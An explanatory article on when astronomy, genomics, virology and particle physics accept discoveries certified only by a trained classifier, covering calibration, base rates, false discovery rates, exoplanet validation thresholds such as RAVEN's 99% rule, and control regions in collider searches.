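# When scientific fields accept discoveries certified only by a trained classifier

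## What it means for a classifier to certify a discovery

In March 2026 a team at the University of Warwick announced 118 newly validated planets. The signals came from TESS, a NASA satellite that records the small dips in starlight when a planet crosses in front of its star. Astronomers prefer to confirm such a planet by measuring its mass, but *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) accepted these 118 on a computed probability. Trained programs, combined with estimates of how common planets and other causes of similar dips are, gave each signal at least a 99% chance of being a planet. Each signal also passed further checks, including one by eye.

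A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then gives each new case a score for belonging to a class, such as "planet" or "virus". Astronomy, particle physics, genomics and drug development all use classifiers to separate real findings from false ones. Scientists usually follow up with a measurement or a laboratory test. If they instead accept a finding as real based only on the classifier's output, the classifier has certified the discovery. How much to trust the result depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse. The most common mistake is to assume that if a classifier is right 99% of the time, 99% of its discoveries are true.

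### From labelled examples to a score

An earlier planet classifier from Warwick shows how such a program is trained. *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* (Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas, 2020) used 8,333 signals from Kepler, the satellite that preceded TESS. Of these, 2,274 were labelled "planet". The rest were known or presumed false positives, about half of them astrophysical (two stars eclipsing each other, for instance) and half produced by noise or the instrument. The team described each signal by about 38 measurements, including the depth and duration of the dip and the temperature of the star. They trained their programs on 80% of the signals, used 10% to choose between versions, and kept the last 10% for a final test.

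One of those programs was a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. Training sets the questions so that the trees sort the labelled signals correctly, and the trees' combined vote on a new signal is its score. The final test has to use signals that were not used in training, since a program can do well on familiar cases by memorizing them. Even then, the test may overstate the classifier's performance because of leakage, which is information about the answer that reaches the classifier in training or testing but would be absent in real use.

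Astronomers can also calculate the probability that a signal is a planet without a classifier. In this older approach, they list the possible explanations (a planet, an eclipsing pair of stars, an eclipsing pair in the background), model what each would look like, and calculate how probable each is given the data. The result depends on the list of explanations and their assumed frequencies, whereas a classifier's output depends on its training examples, so a wrong label or a missing type of false positive causes errors. Armstrong and colleagues report that by 2020, over 30% of the roughly 4,000 known planets had been accepted on the basis of a calculated probability. The large majority of those calculations came from a single explicit-model program called vespa, so explicit models have the longest track record in the field.

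By itself, a classifier's score only ranks cases. LucaProt, a neural network that looks for an enzyme typical of RNA viruses, gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1, and its developers count anything above 0.5 as viral, according to the review *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the sequence is viral, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1. Squaring every score would keep the order the same but change 0.8 to 0.64. A program can therefore rank cases very well and still need correction before its scores can be read as probabilities. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes this point about the standard measures of ranking quality.

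### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the cases that score 0.7 belong to the class. In symbols, P(real | score = s) = s for every s. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting. Forecasts of an 80% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days that get that forecast, so a single dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong. The paper reprints 123 forecasts published in 1920, of which 15 gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%. It rained on eight of those 15 days, or 53%, which suggests that the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range, though 15 days is a small sample.

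Nobody can check calibration on a single case. A 99% probability for a particular planet describes a large group of similar signals, and somebody must have examined such a group. Silva Filho and colleagues note that many learning algorithms produce overconfident scores unless their developers take precautions. Developers usually correct the scores by comparing them with known answers on cases held back from training and fitting a correction curve.

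Calibrating probabilities near the top of the scale takes a lot of data. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that they would need at least 10,000 test planets to determine a probability of 99% to within one percentage point. That estimate is cautious, because a thousand cases that truly deserve 99% would contain about ten errors, give or take three, which is enough to tell 99% from 97%. But they had only 2,274 labelled planets for training, tuning and testing together, so they generated 10,000 artificial planets and 10,000 artificial false positives by interpolating between real ones. This made the calibration more precise, but it added no new kinds of planet or false positive and, as they acknowledge, did not remove any bias in the original labels.

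### The same classifier at two base rates

The base rate, or prior, is the share of all cases that are true, before considering the evidence on any particular one. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 signals, of which 1% are real, and correctly labels 99% of the real signals and 99% of the false ones. It passes 990 of the 1,000 real signals and 990 of the 99,000 false ones, so half of its discoveries are false. If half of the signals were real, only one discovery in a hundred would be false.

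| | 1% of signals real | 50% of signals real |
|---|---|---|
| Real signals | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| False signals | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Real signals passed | 990 | 49,500 |
| False signals passed | 990 | 500 |
| Share of passed signals that are false | 50% | 1% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a signal is real after the program passes it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the rate at which the program passes real signals divided by the rate at which it passes false ones, here 99% divided by 1%, or 99. At a base rate of 1%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 99 makes them even. At a base rate of 50%, the odds start even and become 99 to 1. To reach 99 to 1 from a base rate of 1%, the program would need a likelihood ratio of 9,801, which means it could pass only about one in 10,000 false signals.

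This also matters for calibration, because developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of true and false examples. A score of 0.99 from such a classifier may be perfectly calibrated when half the signals are real, but when only 1% are real, the same score corresponds to a probability of 50%. The developers of RAVEN, the software behind the 118 planets, train on balanced sets, so they multiply in separate estimates of how often planets and false signals occur. *Identification of mobile genetic elements with geNomad* (Camargo, Roux and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a program that finds viruses in mixed genetic material. The error rate at a given score changed with the make-up of the sample, so the developers added an optional step that estimates the make-up from the whole batch and adjusts the scores accordingly.

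The base rate is itself an estimate, and sometimes a disputed one. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) estimated that, of the single-letter changes in human genes that alter a protein, 4.41% cause disease. Earlier work had assumed 10%, based on clinical experience. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability that a variant causes disease would be 82% with a base rate of 4.41% and 92% with a base rate of 10%.

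Cases on the same list can also differ in how likely they were to be real before the test. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) gives an example that uses ordinary statistical tests, not trained classifiers. If 90% of all genes tested are false leads, one gene's test result leaves a 40% chance that it is a false lead. If biologists already had reason to give that particular gene an even chance of being a false lead, the same result leaves a 6.9% chance.

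### Three measures of error

The false-positive probability is the chance that one accepted case, such as a particular planet or virus, is not what its discoverers say. The false discovery proportion is the share of entries in one list of discoveries that are false. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of that share, averaged over all the ways the experiment and its analysis might have turned out. People often confuse all three with the false positive rate, which is the share of false cases that a classifier accepts. In the table above, the false positive rate is 1% in both columns, but the share of discoveries that are false is 50% in one and 1% in the other.

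Scientists would most like to know the false discovery proportion of their list, which is the fraction of its discoveries that are false. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) explains that scientists who study proteins cannot measure this proportion directly, so they aim to control its average. They estimate that average by adding decoys and hidden "entrapment" cases known to be false.

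The false-positive probabilities of everything on a list add up to the expected number of false entries, and dividing that sum by the length of the list gives an estimate of the FDR. *Bayesian Integrative Detection of Structural Variations With False Discovery Rate Control* uses this relation to set a cutoff for detecting large rearrangements in DNA. Suppose a list has 100 discoveries, of which 90 strong cases each have a 0.1% chance of being false and ten weak ones each have a 9.1% chance. The sum is 1, so the FDR is 1%, but anyone who picks one of the weak cases to study has a one in eleven chance of picking a false one. If the errors are independent, about a third of such lists would contain no false entries, while others would contain two or three.

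Efron shows that this unevenness is normal. A case that barely clears the threshold is more likely to be false than the average case on the list. In data on 6,033 genes from prostate cancer patients and healthy men, the error probability at the threshold was roughly double the average beyond it. Capping the false-positive probability of every entry also caps the FDR, but individual entries can exceed a cap placed only on the FDR. Planet validation caps the probability for each planet. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected number of false planets among 118 validated at 99% or better is at most 1.2. If the probabilities share a flaw, the errors will tend to occur together.

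### Four roles for a classifier

The harm a badly calibrated score can do depends on what happens after the classifier has run. In its most limited role, a classifier only helps people choose what to examine next. Astronomers use classifiers to rank planet candidates before committing telescope time to them, and drug developers use them to rank compounds before buying or making any. A poor ranking wastes effort and pushes good candidates down the list, but researchers still rely on telescope observations or laboratory tests to confirm any discovery.

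Particle physicists instead train the classifier to recognise collisions that might contain a new particle, keep the high-scoring ones, and then run a separate statistical test comparing how many remain with what known physics predicts. Such classifiers are practically standard in searches by ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, according to *A method for approximating optimal statistical significances with machine-learned likelihoods* (2022). They can make a signal much easier to detect. If 100 interesting collisions are mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the number of ordinary collisions fluctuates randomly by about 100, its square root, which hides the signal. A classifier that keeps half of the interesting collisions and 1% of the ordinary ones leaves 50 interesting collisions against a fluctuation of 10. *Full-event anomaly detection for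 new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026), which proposes a search at a future machine, measures its classifier by this kind of improvement. Any claim of discovery rests on the excess over the ordinary background, not on any single collision, so it depends on how well that background is estimated.

In clinical genetics, a laboratory deciding whether a variant causes disease combines the program's score with other evidence, such as how common the variant is in the population and what experiments show about its effect. Pejaver and colleagues state that a predictor cannot classify a variant alone, and much of their work determines how much weight a given score should carry.

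The last category is the sole verdict, where the classifier's output alone decides the individual case. It includes planets validated using a probability from a trained program, and most viruses known only from sequence data. Camargo and colleagues ran their program over 2.7 trillion letters of genetic sequence and reported millions of viruses and plasmids (small DNA molecules that pass between bacteria). According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Virus Detection*, LucaProt helped identify 161,979 putative species of RNA virus.

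Drug regulators accept the opposite kind of verdict, that a substance is harmless in one specific respect. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), a manufacturer need not test whether an impurity damages DNA if the daily dose is small enough and neither of two prediction programs flags it. One program uses machine learning and the other applies explicit rules written by chemists, so the verdict does not rest on the classifier alone.

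A classifier can be the "sole" certifier of a discovery even when researchers also do other checks. The Warwick team inspected its best candidates and dropped ten, and the LucaProt researchers also ran a conventional search. But all these cases lack an independent measurement, a check by a different instrument or physical effect whose errors would have different causes.

### Why fields accept a sole verdict

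The most obvious reason is the number of candidates. The Warwick search began with 5,664,552 candidate signals. By August 2025 astronomers had found more than 7,000 serious candidates in TESS data and confirmed or validated almost 700 of them. To confirm a planet properly, they measure how much its gravity makes its star wobble, which takes many hours on oversubscribed instruments.

Often the follow-up is impossible. Most of Kepler's candidates orbit stars too faint for the wobble measurement, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so without a computed probability they would in practice have remained candidates indefinitely. Virologists face a similar problem with sequences from soil or seawater. In many cases nobody has grown the virus or its host, so there is no specimen to test.

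For impurities in drugs, by contrast, there is a cheap and well-established test on bacteria, and its result takes precedence over the software's wherever a manufacturer has run it. Regulators choose not to require the test for small doses, and chemists understand well which structures react with DNA.

How much a mistake matters also depends on the use. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rule for setting the threshold of a calibrated classifier. If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 80%. By the same rule, the astronomers' 99% threshold amounts to treating a false planet as 99 times as bad as a missed one. That seems strict for someone who wants to count planets by size and orbit, since a catalogue with 1% false entries gives nearly the same totals, provided the false entries are not concentrated in one range of size and orbit. Someone about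 to spend several nights of telescope time on a single planet needs the probability for that planet, and the average over the catalogue is of little use.

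## How astronomy's rules turn a computed probability into a planet

Astronomers who accept a planet at 99% probability are judging a small, repeating dip in a star's brightness. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a share of the light equal to the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. For a star like the Sun, that share is about 1% for a planet the size of Jupiter and less than 0.01% for one the size of Earth. The depth of the dip gives the planet's size, and the time between dips gives its orbital period. Neither gives its mass, and several things other than planets can produce the same dip.

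### What else can cause the dip

The usual false positive is an eclipsing binary, two stars that pass in front of each other as they orbit. A star normally blocks far more light than a planet, but light from a third star can dilute the eclipse until it looks like a planet's transit. TESS is prone to this because each of its pixels covers a patch of sky about 21 arcseconds wide, which often holds several stars. Suppose a faint pair behind the target star gives off 1% as much light as the target and dims by 20% during an eclipse. The total light drops by about 0.2%, as it would if a planet five times as wide as Earth crossed a Sun-like target. Such a pair may be in the background by chance, or it may orbit the target as part of a triple star system.

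If a planet orbits a fainter companion of the target star, its dip looks too shallow and astronomers underestimate its size. They disagree on whether to count such a planet as a false positive. Armstrong and colleagues do. Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest*, treat it as a planet and accept that some of their listed radii are too small. So "99% likely to be a planet" means slightly different things in the two papers.

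Temperature changes in the spacecraft and cosmic rays striking the detector can also produce faint dips that seem to repeat. In the Warwick search of TESS data, Lafarga and colleagues found a large cluster of signals with periods near 14 days. They attribute most of these signals to the instrument, because 14 days is about half the length of the blocks of about 27 days in which TESS watches each part of the sky.

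Astronomers can rule out many false candidates from the brightness data alone. A second, shallower dip between the main ones suggests that the orbiting object emits light, as a star does. If every other dip is deeper, two different stars are probably eclipsing each other in turn. If the centre of the light shifts sideways during the dip, the signal comes from a neighbouring star.

Measuring the object's mass settles most of the remaining doubt, because even the lightest stars are about 80 times as massive as Jupiter. To do this, astronomers spread the star's light into a spectrum and look for a regular shift in its lines as the planet pulls the star back and forth. The shifts are tiny, since Jupiter moves the Sun at about 12 metres per second and Earth moves it at about 9 centimetres per second. Spreading the light also leaves little of it at each wavelength, so the method needs a bright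 star. Most of Kepler's candidates orbit stars fainter than magnitude 14, over a thousand times too faint for the naked eye.

### How 99% became the convention

Before Kepler, according to Morton and colleagues, every survey for transiting planets required a mass measurement. Kepler produced thousands of candidates for which nobody could get one, so astronomers began to accept planets by showing that every other explanation was very improbable. They first did this with a program called BLENDER, one candidate at a time. Another group argued that when a star has several candidates, they are probably planets, because false positives are rare enough that two or more are unlikely to occur on the same star. By 2014, astronomers had used that argument to validate more than 800 planets with 99% confidence.

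The program vespa made the calculation automatic. For each explanation i on its list, it calculates

Pr(i) = πᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ

The prior πᵢ is how common such a system is, and the likelihood Lᵢ is how well the observed dip matches the dips such systems produce. To find Lᵢ, the program simulates a realistic population of one type of system, such as background eclipsing binaries, and reduces each simulated dip to a trapezoid with a depth, duration and steepness. It then calculates how often that population produces a trapezoid like the observed one.

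vespa is an explicit model, not a trained classifier. A calculation of this kind always shares out 100% among the explanations on the list. A planet can therefore come out on top even if it fits the data badly, as long as everything else fits worse. Morton and colleagues tried to guard against this by adding two artificial explanations, one for dips with steeper sides than any simulated planet's and one for unusually long dips. A signal that fits neither a planet nor a binary can then end up in one of these instead.

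"False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest" used the program vespa to compute false-positive probabilities for 7,056 Kepler signals. Of these, 1,935 had less than a 1% chance of being a false positive, and 1,284 of those were newly accepted as planets. To be accepted, a signal also had to be strong, and a separate analysis had to give at least a 99% probability that the dip in brightness came from the target star. The paper also added 0.06 percentage points to each false-positive probability to cover contamination from distant stars that vespa does not model. If the probabilities are calibrated, at most about 13 of the 1,284 should be false.

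The paper calls the 1% limit "clearly an arbitrary choice" and justifies it by precedent, citing the 800 planets of 2014 and a smaller set from Kepler's second mission. The limit was not derived by weighing harms against benefits. Later teams adopted it because the field already used it, and they kept it when they replaced the explicit models with trained classifiers.

Armstrong and colleagues made that change in 2020 and validated 50 Kepler planets. In 2022, Valizadegan and colleagues introduced ExoMiner, a deep neural network, and used it to validate 301 more. *RAVEN* (Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes that ExoMiner's developers have since adapted it to TESS to screen and rank candidates, but have not used that version to validate any planets.

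### From four scores to a planet

The 2020 method starts with four classifiers: the random forest described earlier, extra trees, a small neural network, and a Gaussian process classifier. Extra trees differs from the random forest mainly in splitting the data at random points. The Gaussian process classifier averages over many possible boundaries between planets and false positives, so its output is already a probability. The other three need the correction against known answers described in the previous section.

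The four models also receive slightly different data. The Gaussian process gets the shape of the dip as 201 brightness values, while the other three get a summary of that shape. Armstrong and colleagues chose different models and inputs so that a quirk of any one would be less likely to decide the outcome.

Next, the method adjusts each score for how common planets and false positives are. If p is the score and π stands for the priors, the formula is

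P(planet) = p·π(planet) / [p·π(planet) + (1 − p)·π(false)]

Most of the priors come from surveys of how often stars have planets or stellar companions, multiplied by the chance that the orbit is tilted so that we see a dip. For a signal that certainly comes from the target star, the paper's figures are these:

| Explanation | Calculation | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Planet crossing the target star | from planet surveys | 0.0308 |
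| Eclipsing binary | from binary surveys | 0.0048 |
| Eclipsing pair in a triple star | 0.48 × 0.0048 | 0.0023 |
| Planet crossing a companion star | 0.27 × 0.0308 | 0.0083 |
| Instrument noise | taken from vespa | 0.00005 |

The false explanations add up to about 0.0155, so a planet is about twice as likely as all of them together before anyone looks at the dip. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by that ratio gives about 197 to 1, or a probability of 0.995. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, which become about 98 to 1, or 0.9898, and the signal just misses the 0.99 threshold. The lowest score that passes is a little above 0.980.

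The priors can also lower the probability that a signal is a planet. Suppose there is an even chance that the dip comes from an unseen background star. The planet's prior halves, and the possible false positives now include binaries and planets at the background star. The same score of 0.99 then gives a probability of only 0.984.

The formula treats the scores as if the classifiers had been trained on equal numbers of planets and false positives, but the training set had more than twice as many false positives. Some of the models correct for this imbalance, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that any remaining bias would favour classifying a signal as a false positive. A bias in that direction is safer for a list of planets, but it means the result is not exactly the probability that the formula describes.

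A classifier will score any signal, even one unlike those it was trained on, so the method has two checks to find signals whose scores mean little. One flags signals with few close neighbours among all the Kepler signals, and it caught 1.2% of them. The other flags signals that the training set represents poorly, and it caught 6.1%. Neither check determines whether a signal is a planet.

The classifiers could not easily use information that was available for only some stars, so the team checked it separately. They withheld validation if sharper images or the Gaia satellite had revealed a neighbour bright enough to cause the dip, if there was evidence that the star was a binary, or if the star had swollen into a subgiant or giant. They also required a strong signal, at least a 95% probability that it came from the target star, and a reliable estimate of that probability.

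A new planet had to pass all of these checks and reach a probability of 0.99 with each of the four classifiers. The team then ran vespa on the 83 candidates that did, and accepted only the 50 for which vespa also gave less than a 1% chance of a false positive. The first planets validated by this method therefore also had the support of an explicit model. That support was not fully independent of the classifiers, because vespa had been used to validate about half of the known Kepler planets and had therefore supplied many of the training labels.

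### RAVEN's simulated planets

RAVEN, the successor for TESS, mostly avoids inherited labels. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues simulated planets and false positives and inserted their dips into the real brightness records of TESS stars. The examples therefore contain real noise, and their correct labels are known because the dips are simulated. Simulation also supplies kinds of false positive that astronomers have rarely or never identified with certainty in real data.

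The simulation covered about 4.6 million stars with planets, but only 115,511 showed a dip deep enough to use. In most of the others, the orbit was tilted the wrong way or the planet was too small. A standard search program then found 44,907 of the inserted planets. Only recovered signals went into training, so the classifiers learned from the sort of planet a real search finds. One group of false positives came from real TESS data. These signals were picked at random, and nearly all are noise or stars that vary in brightness, though a few may be true planets.

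The team also split the false positives into eight classes. For each class, two classifiers compare "planet" with that one alternative, and RAVEN averages their scores. One classifier is a Gaussian process, and the other is a set of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. RAVEN then adjusts the average with priors, except for the class of real noise signals, whose frequency nobody can estimate well.

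RAVEN calculates the prior for a type of system by multiplying its frequency by the chance that TESS data would show its dip and the chance that the search would find it. For false positives on neighbouring stars, the prior also depends on the probability that the signal comes from the target. The table gives priors for three of the classes, calculated from the paper's figures before adjustment for the particular star, and the score a signal would need to reach 99%.

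| | Frequency | Dip visible | Search finds it | Prior | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.302 | 0.0249 | 0.389 | 0.0029 | |
| Eclipsing binary | 0.039 | 0.1978 | 0.956 | 0.0074 | 0.996 |
| Eclipsing pair in a triple star | 0.0156 | 0.1109 | 0.892 | 0.0015 | 0.981 |
| Planet crossing a companion star | 0.0453 | 0.0047 | 0.464 | 0.0001 | 0.770 |

In the Kepler calculation, a planet was about six times as likely as an eclipsing binary. In RAVEN's, the binary is two and a half times as likely as the planet, mainly because RAVEN accounts for how much easier binaries are to see and find. The two calculations also cover different ranges of orbits and sizes. Under RAVEN's priors, a score of 0.99 against the binary class would give a probability of only 0.975. Both methods use a 99% threshold, but the strength of evidence needed to reach it depends heavily on how the developers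 estimate the priors.

RAVEN calculates the probability that a signal is a planet rather than each simulated alternative, and its final probability is the lowest of these. If a signal has a probability of 0.8 against a background binary and over 0.99 against every other alternative, its RAVEN probability is 0.8. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues describe this as conservative because one plausible alternative is enough to prevent validation. They also state that the final probability is not the overall probability that the signal is a planet, because each comparison ignores the other alternatives.

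The difference can matter near the threshold. Suppose a signal scores exactly 99% against each of the seven simulated classes. Each alternative is 1/99 as likely as a planet, and together they are 7/99 as likely, so the overall probability of a planet is about 93%. If one alternative is much more likely than the rest, which is probably the usual case, the overall probability stays close to 99%. The earlier figure of at most 1.2 false planets among the 118 therefore assumes that the alternatives do not add up in this way. In the team's calibration test, the classifiers for three of the classes, including noise, were also somewhat overconfident at high scores, but the team judged the effect too small to matter.

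### How 143 signals passed

Lafarga and colleagues required more than the 99% figure. They first dropped every signal that scored below 0.9 against the noise class, which reduced 5.66 million signals to 14,815. Requiring a RAVEN probability of at least 0.9 left 3,899. They then removed signals that probably came from another star, dips that changed depth too much between observing blocks, and signals whose true period was a multiple or fraction of the reported one. The classifiers had not learned to recognise these period errors, so people had to find them by eye.

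To be validated, a candidate needed a score against noise and a RAVEN probability of at least 0.99 each. Both had to meet that threshold twice, first when calculated from the search's rough period and depth, and again after a more careful fit to the data. The signal also had to show at least three complete dips, and the planet could be no more than eight times as wide as Earth. Brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) and the smallest stars are about as wide as giant planets, so astronomers cannot use the dip to distinguish them. In the vespa results for Kepler, candidates more than 15 times as wide as Earth had an average false-positive probability of 84%. The team rejected ten weak or noisy candidates by eye, though it expected most of them to be real planets.

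Of the 143 signals that passed, 25 were already known planets, 87 were known candidates, and 31 were previously unreported. The last two groups make up the 118 new planets.

Without the recalculation, 220 signals would have passed, but 77 of them fell below 0.99 after small changes to their measured period, timing or depth. Lafarga and colleagues conclude that such changes can move a probability by a percentage point or more, which is as large as the gap between the threshold and certainty. Requiring signals to pass both calculations removes those that passed one by luck, but the size of these shifts also suggests that the difference between 98.5% and 99.2% for a single planet means very little.

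### TRICERATOPS and the value of a sharp image

Most validations of individual TESS planets use TRICERATOPS, which, like vespa, is an explicit model rather than a trained classifier. It compares 18 configurations of stars and planets, three of which count as a planet, and takes particular account of known stars near the target. To be validated, a candidate must have a total false-positive probability below 1.5%, which still rounds to 1%, and a probability below 0.1% that the signal comes from a known neighbouring star.

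*Validation of Ariel candidates orbiting K-M stars* (2026) notes that the program does not account for instrument noise or changes in the star's own brightness. Astronomers have to rule those out separately. RAVEN includes them, but without a prior probability.

TRICERATOPS can also use new observations. Astronomers often photograph the target with a large telescope and calculate the faintest neighbour the image would have revealed at each distance from the star. The program then discards any explanation that needs a brighter neighbour. In *Are habitable-zone TESS Objects of Interest really there?* (2026), four planets met both limits with such images. Without the images, the planets' false-positive probabilities were between 1.5% and 5.5%, so none would have passed clearly. Collier and colleagues tested the effect more widely in *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical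 Validation* (2026), which covers 443 TESS candidates. Escolà-Rodrigo reports in *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) that leaving out the image raised the false-positive probability for 88% of the candidates that had one.

An image like this provides new evidence about the particular star that a classifier using only TESS data does not have. It rules out some of the alternatives to a planet, but it does not independently measure the planet.

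The computed probabilities can be very unstable. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* gives a false-positive probability of 0.0000000016% for the planet TOI-6662 b. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) used the same program, with an image from the same instrument, and got 0.35%, which is about 200 million times higher. Both figures are under the limit, and in both analyses the planet fails validation without the image, so the verdicts agree. But the two analyses share most of their inputs, so an error in those inputs would affect both.

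Results near the limit need more caution. The program uses random sampling, so Escolà-Rodrigo averaged 20 runs for each candidate. The average for TOI-7721.01 was 1.37%, which passes a 1.5% limit but would fail a 1% limit. Escolà-Rodrigo counts the candidate as validated but calls the validation marginal.

Some planets have support from more than one method. RAVEN's 118 planets include TOI-5736 b, which circles its star in under 16 hours. *From Earths to Super-Earths* (Gomez Barrientos, Knutson and colleagues, 2025) had already validated it with TRICERATOPS+, an extended version of TRICERATOPS that uses dips observed in several colours. A planet blocks nearly the same share of light at every colour, whereas a blend of differently coloured stars usually produces dips whose depth varies with colour. Neither team needed the planet's mass. They used different software and partly different observations,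 so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second run of the same program.

### What it takes to get on the list

For most astronomers, a planet becomes official when the NASA Exoplanet Archive lists it. The archive's long-standing criteria require an estimated mass of no more than 30 times Jupiter's, publication in a peer-reviewed paper, and enough follow-up or validation to make a false positive unlikely. The criteria don't define "unlikely" numerically, so authors and referees generally apply the 99% convention. A planet can qualify without a measured mass, and the archive marks it "confirmed", as it does planets with measured masses. Anyone who needs the distinction has to look up how each planet was accepted.

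Gravitational-wave astronomers use a much lower threshold. Their detectors record tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. A merger happens once and usually gives off no detectable light, so astronomers normally have nothing to follow up. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, which run the detectors, list a candidate if its probability of astrophysical origin is at least one half. GWTC-4.0, the catalogue they released in 2025, added 128 candidates under this rule.

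This probability also comes mainly from explicit models. The search programs check the data against calculated waveforms and estimate how often noise alone would produce an equally good match. They then compare that rate with the expected rate of real mergers. A candidate that barely makes the list is as likely to be noise as a merger.

Under the previous section's rule for thresholds, a limit of one half treats a false entry and a missed one as equally bad. The lower limit works because the catalogue publishes each event's probability, so researchers can choose a stricter cut. Studies of the black-hole population usually do, for example by keeping a candidate only if noise would produce a signal at least as strong less than once a year.

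Researchers have begun to use trained classifiers to add events under the same rule. AresGW is a neural network trained to recognise simulated mergers in real detector noise. Its developers searched data from 2019 and 2020 and reported several black-hole mergers that the official catalogue had not listed. They measured how often noise and simulated mergers reached each score, and used those rates, rather than the raw score alone, to calculate the probability that a candidate was astrophysical. They kept the candidates with a probability above one half.

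## How particle physics keeps the classifier apart from the claim

Particle physicists base a discovery on an excess of collisions because they can rarely be sure what a single collision produced. A Higgs boson decays almost instantly, and ordinary processes can leave nearly the same debris in the detector. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how well physicists can estimate how many ordinary collisions the classifier lets through.

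### From simulated collisions to a count

A typical search begins with programs that simulate millions of collisions and the detector's response to them. Some of these collisions contain the particle that physicists are looking for (the signal), and the rest contain only known processes (the background). The signal and background labels are correct by construction, as they are for RAVEN's simulated planets. Physicists train a classifier on the simulated collisions, choose a minimum score, and keep the real collisions that reach it.

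Physicists then have to estimate how many background collisions also reached the minimum score. They can use simulation, but they prefer to measure the background in real data, using a control region. This is a set of collisions that resemble the selected ones but should include little or no signal. If the new particle would appear as a bump at one mass, the masses on either side can serve as the control region. Physicists apply the same minimum score there, count the remaining collisions, and interpolate. If there are no suitable neighbouring masses, they may define a control region by reversing one of the selection requirements, and use simulation only for the ratio of background counts between the two regions.

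The last step is to compare the expected and observed numbers of events. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) gives the significance, to a first approximation, as the size of the excess divided by the standard deviation of the background. In the first section's example, a classifier left 100 ordinary collisions and 50 with a new particle, so physicists expect 100 events from the background and see 150. The background's standard deviation is 10, so the excess of 50 is five standard deviations, or five sigma.

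This assumes that they know the expected background exactly. If n is the observed count, b the expected background and f its fractional uncertainty, the significance becomes

Z = (n − b) / √(b + (fb)²)

| Uncertainty on the background | Standard deviation | Significance of 150 events |
|---|---|---|
| None | √100 = 10 | 5.0 sigma |
| 5% | √(100 + 25) = 11.2 | 4.5 sigma |
| 10% | √(100 + 100) = 14.1 | 3.5 sigma |

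The differences in sigma are larger than they look, because background alone would produce a five-sigma excess about once in 3.5 million tries but a 3.5-sigma excess about once in 5,000. A control region with 100 events gives a background estimate of 100 ± 10 (the bottom row). One four times as large gives 400 ± 20, which scales down to 100 ± 5 (the middle row). The Gaussian formula also slightly overstates the significance for counts this small. An exact calculation with no uncertainty on the background gives about 4.6 sigma instead of 5.

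More data reduces random fluctuations but may not reduce the uncertainty on the background. If the excess is half the size of the background and the background uncertainty stays at 10%, the significance cannot exceed five sigma, however long the experiment runs.

### What a poor classifier can and cannot do

Here is the same search with four classifiers of different quality, assuming a perfectly known background:

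| Classifier | Signal kept | Background kept | Events left (signal, background) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100, 10,000 | 1.0 sigma |
| Good | 50% | 1% | 50, 100 | 5.0 sigma |
| Mediocre | 50% | 4% | 50, 400 | 2.5 sigma |
| Useless | 10% | 10% | 10, 1,000 | 0.3 sigma |

With the mediocre classifier, physicists would miss the particle. If the particle does not exist, only background passes either classifier, and physicists can correctly predict how much by applying the same cut to the control region. If the mediocre classifier lets through four times as much background as its designers intended, the prediction also rises fourfold. On average there is no excess, and a false five-sigma result would still require a 1-in-3.5-million fluctuation.

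If physicists measure the background in data after the classifier cut, a poor classifier reduces their sensitivity but does not by itself create a false discovery. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) makes the same point in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* about searches that count events in histogram bins. Imperfect training makes these searches less sensitive but does not bias the result. Calibration hardly matters either, because the cut depends only on how the classifier ranks the collisions. A planet validated on its classifier score lacks this protection because the claim rests on the score itself, so any error in the score carries over to the claim.

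The protection works only if the cut keeps the same fraction of background in the control region as in the selected region, and it may not. A classifier trained to find a particle of one mass can learn to give higher scores to collisions near that mass, even if mass is not an input, because other measurements are correlated with it. It then keeps a larger fraction of the background at that mass than on either side. Suppose it keeps 1% of the background in the neighbouring regions but 1.5% of the 10,000 background collisions in between. Physicists would expect 100 events and find 150, a five-sigma excess made entirely of background. To prevent this, they leave out measurements that reveal the mass, penalise the classifier during training if its score depends on mass, and check in simulation that the cut does not produce a bump in the background.

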